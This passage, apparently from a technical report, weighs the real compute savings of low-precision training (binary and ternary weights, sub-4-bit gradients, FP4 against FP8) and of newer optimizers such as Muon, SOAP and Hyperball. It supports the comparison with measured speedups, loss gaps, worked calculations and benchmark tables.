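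The 90 percent figure may not hold for large models. Veldanda tested the same split on the 60,000-parameter transformers. The split schedule beat all-ternary training only when the ternary stage used about ten times the peak learning rate of the full-precision stage. At an ordinary fine-tuning rate, its loss was 15 percent higher than with all-ternary training. Veldanda did not tune the learning rate of the all-ternary runs, so they may have performed worse than they could have.

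### Training without master weights

Master weights and optimizer statistics can take far more memory than the low-bit weights. Bonin (2026), in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, counts 97 bits for every binary weight: one for the weight, 32 for the master copy and 64 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. Bonin replaces the other 96 bits with a buffer of 2 to 8 bits, which adds up the updates until they are large enough to flip the weight between 1 and −1.

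A 4-bit buffer has 16 levels between −1 and 1, about 0.13 apart. The weight flips when the buffer reaches the end of the range opposite the weight's current sign. A typical update is only about 0.001, so rounding to the nearest level would discard it. Stochastic rounding instead moves the buffer by a whole level about once every 130 updates. When Bonin used nearest rounding, training stopped at every buffer size.

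In models with up to 19 million binary weights, training with an 8-bit buffer and a cap on the size of each update gave a final loss between 2.3 percent lower and 2.9 percent higher than standard binary training. A 4-bit buffer cuts the memory for training each weight by a factor of 19, but the loss was 3 to 18 percent higher than with the 8-bit buffer, and the gap grew with model size. The memory savings could let a phone or laptop adapt a binary model to new data, but the method does not reduce the computation needed for gradients.

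### Gradients below four bits

A training run can take full advantage of arithmetic below 4 bits only if the gradients also have fewer than 4 bits. But the noise that stochastic rounding adds to them grows quickly as bits disappear. If a group of values spans a range R and the b-bit grid is evenly spaced, the variance that rounding adds to each value is at most

R² / (4 × (2^b − 1)²)

Compared with 4 bits, this limit is 4.6 times higher at 3 bits, 25 times higher at 2 bits and 225 times higher at 1 bit.

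*1-Bit FQT* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduces this noise by allocating bits unevenly. Some training examples have gradients with a much wider range than others, and these gradients cause most of the rounding noise. The best version of the method keeps about a quarter of the examples' gradients, stores those in 4 bits and drops the rest, for an average of 1 bit. It chooses examples at random, with a higher probability for those with a wide range, and divides each gradient it keeps by the probability of keeping it, so the gradients stay correct on average. Weights and activations also use 1 bit each.

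The method worked for fine-tuning, with a clear loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues started from binary networks trained with full-precision gradients and adapted them to new tasks:

| Network and tasks | Score with 32-bit gradients | Score with 1-bit gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, six image datasets | 66.1 | 60.5 |
| VGGNet-16, six image datasets | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| BERT, language understanding | 63.2 | 54.8 |

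Training from scratch failed. ResNet-18 averaged 13.9 percent on the six image datasets and scored below 6 percent on four of them, compared with an average of 60.7 percent when it started from a trained network. Gao and colleagues found that gradients span a wider range when training starts from scratch, which makes the rounding noise worse. They wrote in 2024 that even 3-bit training from scratch was still an open problem.

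No published run since then appears to have trained a language model from scratch with gradients below 4 bits, but it may still be possible. Gao and colleagues' failed runs used small image networks, and the weights and activations also had only 1 bit, so the gradients may not have been the only cause of failure. Newer methods such as MS-EDEN add less noise at 4 bits, and a similar method might work at 3.

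Reducing only the gradients to 2 or 3 bits would not speed up training on a chip whose speed depends on the wider of the two inputs. The weights and activations would also have to drop to 2 or 3 bits, and QuEST's results suggest that the model would then need so many more parameters that it would cost more to train than a 4-bit one.

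## How much compute lower precision saves after its costs

Four bits is the lowest precision developers have used for most of a large language model's training arithmetic, so the saving that matters now comes from going from 8 bits to 4. Chips multiply matrices two or three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8, but complete training steps ran only about 20 percent faster in chip makers' own tests. Training in 4 bits also leaves the model with a higher loss, and making up the difference can take as much compute as the faster steps save.

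### Peak rates and measured speedups

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) collects NVIDIA's published peak rates for matrix multiplication, in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper generation) | 990 | 1,979 | – |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |

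Comparisons across chip generations combine the speedup from lower precision with the speedup from newer hardware. NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* claims matrix multiplication seven times as fast as on Hopper. The B300's peak FP4 speed is 6.8 times the H100's peak FP8 speed, but the B300 is also 2.3 times as fast as the H100 when both use FP8.

Speedups for whole training runs are much smaller. NVIDIA compared the speed of 8-bit and 4-bit training with BF16 on B200 chips, keeping the last four layers of the 4-bit model in BF16. Panferov and colleagues ran models with 3.3 billion to 11 billion parameters on a server with eight B200s. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on the similar GB200, first with NVIDIA's standard software and then with custom code.

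| Measured by | Format | Peak speedup over BF16 | Measured speedup over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (vendor figure) | FP8 | 2 | 1.33 |
| NVIDIA (vendor figure) | MXFP8 | 2 | 1.32 |
| NVIDIA (vendor figure) | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.59 |
| Panferov and colleagues | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.48–1.68 |
| Hu, standard software | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.47 |
| Hu, custom code | MXFP4 | 4 | 2.01 |

A simple calculation reproduces NVIDIA's figures. Suppose half of the time in a BF16 step goes to multiplications that speed up in line with the peak rate, and the other half doesn't change:

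8 bits: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2) = 1.33

4 bits: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.60

If multiplication takes half of training time, even infinitely fast multiplication would only double the speed of training. The share of time spent on other work depends on the model and the software, though, and Hu's custom code slightly exceeded the twofold limit. NVIDIA's 4-bit run also benefited from needing less memory, which let each chip process twice as many sequences at a time.

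Mixture-of-experts models use even less of a chip's peak speed, because they split the arithmetic into smaller pieces and send tokens between chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations per second per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, or 19 percent of the chip's FP8 peak. The GB200 reached 1,048 trillion, about 21 percent of its FP8 peak.

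### Where the rest of the time goes

Panferov and colleagues also broke down the time for a 1.1-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. NVFP4 made training 1.85 times as fast as BF16. Adding up their timings for the forward and backward passes gives these shares of the 4-bit run:

| Operation | Share of time |
|---|---|
| 4-bit matrix multiplication | 22% |
| Attention | 20% |
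| Output layer | 15% |
| Normalization | 14% |
| Finding scales, rotating and rounding | 13% |
| Everything else | 16% |

If the 4-bit multiplications took no time, this run would be only 1.28 times as fast. Larger models spend more of their time on multiplication, so the speedup on the B200 server rose from 1.48 for the smallest model to 1.68 for the largest.

Attention gains little speed from fewer bits because only part of its work is matrix multiplication. Between its two matrix products, it computes a softmax, which turns scores into weights by taking exponentials. A separate part of the chip does this, and lower-precision multiplication doesn't speed it up. *Attn-QAT* (2026) tested 4-bit attention for running finished models. On the B200, it was at most 1.3 times as fast as BF16, and rounding the second product as well made it slower than BF16. On the B300, which computes exponentials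 twice as fast, it was up to 1.74 times as fast as BF16.

Lower-precision arithmetic doesn't automatically reduce communication between chips either. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* keeps gradients in FP32 when chips add up their results, and uses BF16 for the sums within a layer that several chips share. Developers can send some data in fewer bits. In the Olmo-core software, MXFP8 cuts the data sent to experts for each token by 48 percent, but the chips still have to exchange routing information and wait for one another. Faster arithmetic can also leave a GPU idle, because the CPU has to launch each operation and the GPU may finish one before the next launch arrives.

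Moving the shared scales along with the values reduces the saving in memory traffic. With scales included, MXFP8 needs 8.25 bits per value, NVFP4 needs 4.5, and MXFP4 needs 4.25. Moving a matrix in NVFP4 instead of MXFP8 therefore cuts traffic by 45 percent.

Lower precision can increase the memory needed to store weights. Olmo-core keeps two MXFP8 copies of each weight, one laid out for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. The two copies take 2.06 bytes per weight, slightly more than the 2 bytes of a single BF16 copy. The FP32 master weight and optimizer statistics take another 12 bytes per weight.

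### Reducing the overhead

Finding scales, rotating and rounding require little arithmetic but move a lot of data. If each step runs as a separate GPU program, or kernel, each one has to read a matrix from memory and write it back. A fused kernel does several steps while the values are still on the chip.

How much fusion helps depends on the format. NVFP4's scale for the whole matrix depends on the largest value in it, so the chip has to scan the entire matrix before it can finish rounding any block. In MXFP4, rounding a block requires only that block's 32 values. With custom fused kernels for both formats, Hu's model processed 32,500 tokens per second per chip in NVFP4 and 37,900 in MXFP4, although the two formats have the same peak rate. With NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software, it processed 27,600. Fusion also kept the slowdown from adding the Hadamard transform to the MXFP4 version below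 2 percent.

Another option is to use a model that needs fewer corrections. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) studies nGPT, a transformer variant with extra normalization. At the largest widths tested, a single nGPT layer in NVFP4, without the Hadamard transform or the search for the largest value in each matrix, ran 3.3 to 3.6 times as fast as a standard layer in BF16. That is close to the fourfold peak, but the measurement excludes time spent between layers and between chips.

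A complete run with a model of this type saved much less. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model with every decoder layer in NVFP4, including the first and last. It trained that way for 4.5 trillion tokens, about 20 percent faster than in BF16. The developers planned to train on the last 1.5 trillion tokens in BF16 while the learning rate fell. Over the full schedule, training would be about 14 percent faster than in BF16 alone.

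### A worked example

The following example is more favorable to 4-bit training than most measurements. Suppose that 15 percent of the time in a BF16 run goes to layers that must stay in BF16, and that 4-bit arithmetic makes all the rest three times as fast. The whole run is then

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/3) = 2.3

times as fast as BF16. If a run entirely in 8 bits is 1.8 times as fast as BF16, moving to 4 bits gives a further speedup of 2.3/1.8, or about 1.28.

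Doubling the speed of the 4-bit part again, from three to six times BF16, raises the total speedup only to 3.4 times. No format can raise the total above 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times, while those layers stay in BF16. The example ignores communication, attention and normalization, which lower the limit further.

The 4-bit run also ends with a higher loss. In the trillion-token runs by Agrusa and colleagues, the loss was about 1 percent higher than with BF16. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, closing that gap takes 1.22 times the compute (1.01^20). If the 8-bit run has no gap of its own, the net speedup is 1.28 / 1.22, or 1.05. It would be 1.09 with the 0.81 percent gap of their mixture-of-experts model and 1.01 with the 1.2 percent gap of their dense model.

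The result depends strongly on both the speedup and the exponent γ. The table gives the net speedup of 4 bits over 8 for a loss gap of 1 percent. Values below 1 mean that the 4-bit run takes longer to reach the same loss. The last column uses Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the scaling law, under which closing a 1 percent gap at Chinchilla's scale takes 1.95 times the compute.

| Speed of 4-bit training relative to 8-bit | γ = 0.10 | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.03 | Chinchilla's scale |
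|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 (NVIDIA's measurement) | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 1.28 (the example) | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 1.90 (4-bit part twice as fast) | 1.72 | 1.56 | 1.37 | 0.98 |

The right-hand columns apply if the gap stays at 1 percent as runs grow, which is roughly what persistent error would imply. If rounding instead has the same effect as losing a fixed 20 percent of the parameters, making up for it takes 1.25 times the compute at any scale, and the example's net speedup would be 1.03. This second assumption fits the gap in Kim and colleagues' 430-million-parameter model as well as the first.

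A developer can instead close the gap by switching to higher precision late in training. If the example run used BF16 for the last 18 percent of training, as NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run did, it would be 1.04 times as fast as an 8-bit run. Switching to 8 bits instead would make it 1.22 times as fast, if that closed the gap equally well. A late switch may therefore close the gap with the least extra compute, keeping most of the speed of 4-bit training.

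### Net savings in practice

The most direct evidence comes from runs that train to a fixed loss. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in FP8 and MXFP4. They used MI355X chips from AMD, which employs most of the team. Each step ran 20 percent faster in MXFP4 than in FP8, but the model needed 8 to 9 percent more tokens to reach the same loss. The net speedup in training time was 9 to 10 percent.

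That result depended on applying a Hadamard transform without random sign flips. With no transform, the model needed 26 to 27 percent more tokens, enough to cancel the time saved by faster steps. Stochastic rounding and the randomized transform, both part of NVIDIA's recipe, kept the fully 4-bit model from reaching the target. The saving therefore depends on the recipe, and a developer who picks the wrong one can lose time.

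In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, another AMD team (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the extra training by resetting weights that flip back and forth between two 4-bit values. Every 200 steps, the software finds weights whose rounded values have moved more than four times as far as their master values, and sets those master values to the current rounded values.

A 20-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model needed 20 percent more steps than in BF16 to reach the target loss without this correction, and 5 percent more with it. Wang and colleagues checked the loss only every 768 steps, so the 5 percent difference is a single interval between checks. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic and measured no speedup, and the runs covered only about 2 billion tokens. In longer runs, 4-bit loss gaps have often widened late in training, so both AMD results may be optimistic about large models.

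Hu's experiment shows how speed and loss trade off in one model over 160 billion tokens. The last column divides the speedup by the compute needed to close the gap, with γ at 0.05:

| Recipe | Speedup over BF16 | Training-loss gap | Net speedup over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, standard software, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.21 |
| NVFP4, standard software, all blocks | 1.47 | 1.34% | 1.13 |
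| MXFP4, fused, with Hadamard transform | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.30 |
| MXFP4, fused, without Hadamard transform | 2.01 | 6.53% | 0.57 |

The fastest recipe has the smallest net speedup after adjusting for its higher loss. None of the four has a net speedup above the 1.32 that NVIDIA measured for MXFP8, which has little or no loss gap. But Hu's data are weaker evidence about net savings than about speed, because the loss gaps come from a single batch at the end of one run per recipe. On a fixed validation set, the MXFP4 model with the Hadamard transform had a loss 0.3 percent lower than the BF16 model, which would leave its speedup intact.

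If models are judged only by their benchmark scores, the whole speedup from lower precision may count as a saving. NVIDIA trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens in BF16, FP8, MXFP8 and NVFP4, and their scores were similar.

### Chips for fewer than four bits

The lowest-precision format NVIDIA lists for Blackwell uses 4 bits, and no major chip maker appears to have announced a training chip with a faster mode below that. NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, speeds up existing formats instead. According to *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), it computes 3.5 times as fast in FP8 as the GB300, but the links between neighboring chips carry only 1.67 times as much data. If a training step on the GB300 spends 20 percent of its time waiting for those links and the rest computing, the same step on Vera Rubin would spend 34 percent of its time waiting, so faster arithmetic would save even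 less.

A 4-bit multiplier is already so small that a 2-bit one would save little. A multiplier's area and energy scale roughly with the number of one-bit products it forms, which is the square of the number of significant bits. BF16 has eight significant bits, counting the implied leading 1, so it needs 64 products. FP8 (E4M3) needs 16, FP4 needs 4, and ternary values need 1. From BF16 to FP4, the count falls by a factor of 16, but the peak rate rises only fourfold on the B200 and sixfold on the B300. The chip also has to align and add the products, keep precise running sums and deliver the data, and the area and energy these tasks need don't fall as quickly as the multiplier's.

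Scales would also take up a larger share of the data in a 2-bit format. With one 8-bit scale for every 16 values, the format needs 2.5 bits per value, so moving the same number of values takes 44 percent less traffic than with NVFP4.

NVIDIA's measurements on the B200 fit a calculation in which half of BF16 training time shrinks in proportion to the peak rate and the other half stays fixed. By this calculation, 4-bit training runs at 1.60 times the speed of BF16. If a 2-bit mode doubled the 4-bit peak rate, training would run at 1.78 times the speed of BF16, 11 percent faster than with 4 bits. But in *QuEST*, 2-bit models needed 4.4 times as many parameters as 4-bit models to reach the same loss.

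## How much newer optimizers save, and whether the saving shrinks with scale

Many researchers have reported that their new optimizers need only half as many tokens as AdamW to reach the same loss. Compared with a carefully tuned AdamW, the best ones need 9 to 29 percent fewer tokens, a token speedup of 1.1 to 1.4. Researchers disagree about whether the speedup shrinks as models grow. Much of the dispute is about how to set a large model's learning rate and its weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

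### How AdamW, Muon and SOAP update a matrix

For each weight w with gradient g, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

η is the learning rate, λ sets the weight decay, ε prevents division by zero, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages forget old gradients. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients about the same step size as weights with large ones. On the first step, m/√v equals the sign of g after a standard correction for averages that start at zero.

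AdamW ignores the fact that the weights form a matrix. Suppose the gradient of a 2-by-2 weight matrix, written row by row, is

G = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

This matrix multiplies the input (1, 1) by 9 and the input (1, −1) by 1, so it contains one strong pattern and one weak one. AdamW's first step is proportional to [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so the weak pattern is missing from the update.

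Muon keeps both patterns and gives them equal strength. It updates the whole matrix W in three steps:

1. Average the gradients: M ← βM + (1 − β)G.
2. Orthogonalize the average. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of its patterns (the singular values). Muon uses O = UVᵀ, which sets every strength to 1.
3. Update the weights: W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηsO, where s depends only on the shape of the matrix.

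In the example, the strengths 9 and 1 both become 1, and O is [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

Computing U and V exactly is slow, so Muon approximates O with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides M by its overall size, so that no strength exceeds 1, and then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each round turns a strength σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. With the simple coefficients a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, the weak pattern in the example rises from 0.11 to 0.52 after four rounds and 0.98 after seven, while the strong one stays close to 1. Practical versions use coefficients that make the strengths converge faster.

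Muon applies only to matrices inside the network, so AdamW still trains the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization weights. Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, recounts that the original Muon did poorly on large language models because its updates were a different size from AdamW's. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, corrected this by setting the updates' scaling factor, s, to 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension.

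SOAP runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system:

1. Keep running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, which record how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together.
2. Find their eigenvectors, Q_L and Q_R.
3. Rotate the gradient: G′ = Q_Lᵀ G Q_R.
4. Apply Adam's two averages and its division to G′, which gives N.
5. Rotate back and update: W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η Q_L N Q_Rᵀ.

In the example, G′ is [[9, 0], [0, 1]]. Adam turns both nonzero entries into 1, and rotating back gives [[1, 0], [0, 1]], the same update as Muon's. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* shows that this holds for any gradient if the optimizers keep no running averages, and that Shampoo, which multiplies the gradient by L^(−1/4) on one side and R^(−1/4) on the other, also gives UVᵀ. Over many steps the updates differ, because SOAP tracks how large the gradient has been along each direction, while Muon makes its update the same size in every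 direction. SOAP's tracking takes extra memory, and for a square matrix it stores six numbers per weight, compared with two for AdamW and one for Muon.

### What tuning leaves of the claimed speedups

An optimizer can look fast because the one it is compared with is badly tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) examined a recipe based on GPT-3 that several earlier papers had used as their AdamW baseline for 100-million-parameter models. Changing only the peak learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large as the speedup many of those papers claimed for their new methods.

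Wen and colleagues then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on Llama-style models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, they tuned every setting of every optimizer, one at a time, until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. The best values differed widely between optimizers. Lion, which uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so giving both the same value would have handicapped one of them.

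To measure speedup, the team fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each competitor's loss. No optimizer had a token speedup above 1.4. Optimizers that rescale each weight's update separately, as AdamW does, stayed below 1.2 on average, while matrix-based optimizers reached about 1.3 for models under 520 million parameters.

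The matrix-based optimizers' speedup was largest for the smallest model, at 1.4 times, and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon was barely ahead of NAdamW, a version of AdamW with a different form of momentum, and the advantage no longer appeared in benchmarks. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent on ten tasks and Muon averaged 66.98 percent. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW for a 7-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio.

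For a model of fixed size, the speedup from matrix-based optimizers grew with the number of training tokens, whereas adding parameters reduced it. Muon was best at low ratios of tokens to parameters, but SOAP and a similar method, Kron, overtook it at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. Developers who train small models on a lot of text may therefore get more than the 1.1-times speedup.

The timing of a comparison also affects the result. The optimizers' loss curves crossed several times as the learning rate decayed, so the one that led at a checkpoint halfway through training could be behind at the end. Some of the larger savings claimed in earlier papers came from such checkpoints.

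### Why another benchmark found different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their ranking differed from that of the other benchmark, where the matrix-based optimizers Muon and SOAP clearly beat MARS. On their largest dense model, with 720 million parameters, the best methods were AdEMAMix and MARS, neither of which is matrix-based. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS corrects the gradient to reduce its noise.

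Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned runs by Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so methods that average or correct them help more.

This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did badly with batches of 16,000 tokens and improved greatly with larger ones. AdEMAMix and MARS also won in their 720-million-parameter runs, which used batches of 1 million tokens, well within the range Wen and colleagues used. Differences in tuning are more likely to explain those results. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models, whereas the best values in Wen and colleagues' benchmark were 0.004 to 0.008 at 520 million parameters. Wen and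 colleagues also tuned a separate learning rate for the embeddings in their Muon runs. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also points to the learning-rate schedule, because Muon sometimes worked better with a schedule other than the cosine one that suited most methods.

Batch size can still change the ranking when all optimizers are tuned equally thoroughly. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, retuned five optimizers at each batch size on a fixed budget of 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it fell to third place, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens and 0.0037 higher at 2 million.

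Dang and colleagues trace the reversals to a trade-off between speed and noise. If the loss curves a hundred times more sharply in one direction than in another, plain gradient descent approaches the minimum a hundred times more slowly along the flatter direction. Newton's method divides each gradient by the curvature, so it progresses equally fast in both, but it also multiplies the gradient noise in the flatter direction by a hundred relative to the sharper one. The harm from this added noise can outweigh the benefit of the added speed when batches are small, but large batches average out most of the noise, so the rescaling helps. They prove that this trade-off can reverse the ranking of the two methods even when both use their best possible learning rate and momentum.

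An optimizer's speedup figure is therefore incomplete without the batch size. But the difference in batch size between the two benchmarks cannot explain the drop in speedup from 1.4 to 1.1, because Wen and colleagues saw that drop within their own experiments. Batch size could still have contributed, since they tuned it for Muon only in smaller models, not at 1.2 billion parameters.

### Whether the speedup has to shrink

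In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues argued that the drop came from the way researchers choose settings for large models. Tuning a billion-parameter model thoroughly takes a lot of compute, so most teams tune a small model and extrapolate. But an extrapolation rule that works for AdamW can be wrong for Muon.

The team derived rules for the learning rate from the maximal update parameterization (μP), a theory of how to keep each layer's pace of learning constant as a network gets wider. AdamW changes every entry of a weight matrix by a similar amount. In a wider layer, more of these changes add up in each output, so the learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/width. Muon's orthogonalization limits how much an update can change a layer's output, so its learning rate for the hidden layers can stay the same as width grows.

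Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, and Qiu and colleagues found by experiment that this fraction should also fall as 1/width. With AdamW, η already falls as 1/width, so λ can stay constant. With Muon, η does not fall, so a constant λ makes the decay too strong in wide models. Over the range of widths that both teams used, 512 to 1,536, the decay would become three times too strong.

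With both rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a compute speedup of about 1.4 over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter. When the researchers kept the learning rate and weight decay constant as the models grew, the speedup quickly disappeared. When they applied AdamW's rule to Muon and scaled both its learning rate and its weight decay as 1/width, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

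The setup closely followed that of Wen and colleagues, including the models' widths and depths. But Wen and colleagues had chosen settings for AdamW and Muon differently. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated four of AdamW's settings, including weight decay, and a full search for one AdamW model confirmed that the predicted settings raised the loss by at most 0.003. For Muon, they extrapolated only the learning rate. They kept weight decay fixed because a single value had always come within 0.0064 of the best loss in the smaller models.

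That tolerance is large compared with the effect in dispute. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, finite data adds about 0.155 to the loss after 193 billion tokens. A token speedup of 1.1 would reduce the loss by only 0.005, and one of 1.4 by 0.018. If imperfect settings raised Muon's loss by 0.013, a speedup of 1.4 would therefore be measured as 1.1. These amounts are approximate because the constants come from other data, but imperfect tuning can easily hide most of an optimizer's advantage.

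Several of the same researchers have since reached a similar diagnosis. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, describe the shrinking gains as something observed under "standard constant decoupled weight decay". They propose Hyperball, a wrapper that removes weight decay altogether. It fixes the overall size R of each weight matrix and the size of each update u:

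W ← R × Normalize(W − ηR × Normalize(u))

Normalize rescales a matrix so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. Fixing the size loses little, because the normalization layers in a modern network largely cancel the scale of a weight matrix. What matters is its direction, and in ordinary training weight decay controls how fast that direction turns. Weights that are too large turn slowly, and weight decay shrinks them until growth and shrinkage balance. For AdamW in this balanced state, an idealized model gives the angle per step as about

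√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

With ηλ = 0.0004 and β₁ = 0.9, each step turns the weights by 0.0065 radians, or 0.37 degrees. η and λ appear in the formula only as a product. To check this, the team doubled η and halved λ in an AdamW run. Some of the weight matrices they tracked grew to twice the size, but the training loss hardly changed. If ηλ were three times too large, as in the Muon example above, each step would turn the weights about 1.7 times as far as it should.

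At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay again had a token speedup of about 1.1 over AdamW. With Hyperball, the speedup was 1.2 to 1.3 and grew with longer training. In the team's 8-billion-parameter runs on 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. On the same scaling-law constants, AdamW would need about twice as many tokens to close that gap, a larger saving than any well-tuned comparison has found. The researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so a weak AdamW baseline may explain part of the gap.

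*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) questions whether the wrapper causes the gain. It finds that Hyperball mainly raises the effective learning rate early in training, and that changing Muon's learning-rate schedule reproduces this behavior. If that is right, Muon could have kept more of its speedup with a better schedule.

Qiu and colleagues' result therefore narrows the claim that the speedup shrinks with scale, but doesn't refute it. The measured speedup of 1.1 still holds for Muon with constant weight decay, and the original team reproduced it in a second model design. But it is no longer good evidence that matrix-based optimizers must lose their advantage in larger models, because two different ways of controlling the weights preserve much more of that advantage. The prediction that AdamW would overtake Muon at 7 billion parameters has the same weakness, because it extrapolates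 from runs with the same constant decay.

Qiu and colleagues' reply has limits too. They trained only at about the Chinchilla ratio, whereas the earlier study went up to 8 times that. Their batches of 120,000 tokens were much smaller than developers use for large models, which they expect understates the gain because matrix-based optimizers benefit more from large batches. They checked the settings of the larger models by doubling and halving them, which would miss a smaller error in the AdamW baseline. And a steady speedup over a sevenfold range of model sizes is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

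### Converting saved tokens into saved hours

Nearly all of these figures count tokens or the operations in the forward and backward passes, and leave out the optimizer's own work. For Muon that work is easy to estimate. Each Newton–Schulz round takes three products of n-by-n matrices, or about 6n³ operations. Training the same matrix takes 6n² operations per token, so with k rounds and a batch of B tokens,

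Muon's work / training work ≈ kn/B

For a width of 4,096, five rounds and a batch of 500,000 tokens, Muon adds about 4 percent. With a batch of 25 million tokens, it adds less than 0.1 percent. The relative overhead is larger in mixture-of-experts models because each expert receives only part of the batch. If 8 of 256 experts process each token, each expert receives one thirty-second of the tokens on average, so the relative overhead for a matrix of the same size is 32 times as large.

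Small experiments can give a misleading picture of an optimizer's speed. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when the two were compared by training time. The standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Muon also depended more on good settings. Judged over the whole validation curve, a randomly chosen configuration was on average 13.7 percent worse than the best one for Muon and 7.5 percent worse for AdamW.

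According to Wen and colleagues, a good implementation keeps the overhead of matrix-based optimizers under 10 percent per step. Measured in training time, a 10 percent overhead would cancel a 1.1x token speedup and reduce a 1.4x speedup to 1.27x. Training would still need fewer tokens in both cases.

### Comparisons with up to 72 billion parameters

In July 2026, NVIDIA published much larger comparisons in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, using two hybrid mixture-of-experts models. One has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them per token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion parameters, uses 8 billion per token, and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each run took about 5 × 10^22 operations, more than 30 times as many as the largest run by Wen and colleagues.

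NVIDIA reports no speedup factor. With the standard batch of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on the 30-billion-parameter model and had fewer loss spikes. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon also ended with a lower loss, despite using batches twice as large as AdamW's. The benchmark scores were as follows:

| Benchmark | 30B, AdamW, 25M batch | 30B, Muon, 25M batch | 30B, Muon, 75M batch | 72B, AdamW, 25M batch | 72B, Muon, 50M batch |
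|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Programming average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

At equal batch size, Muon matches or beats AdamW in every row of the table, but several differences are tiny. On the larger model, Muon is 4.5 points better at programming and 3.2 points worse at mathematics. The programming gain is not much larger than chance could produce, since programming averages varied by about 6 percent between repeats of the same NVFP4 recipe in Agrusa and colleagues' experiments. The table supports a modest advantage for Muon and shows no sign that AdamW has overtaken it at this scale.

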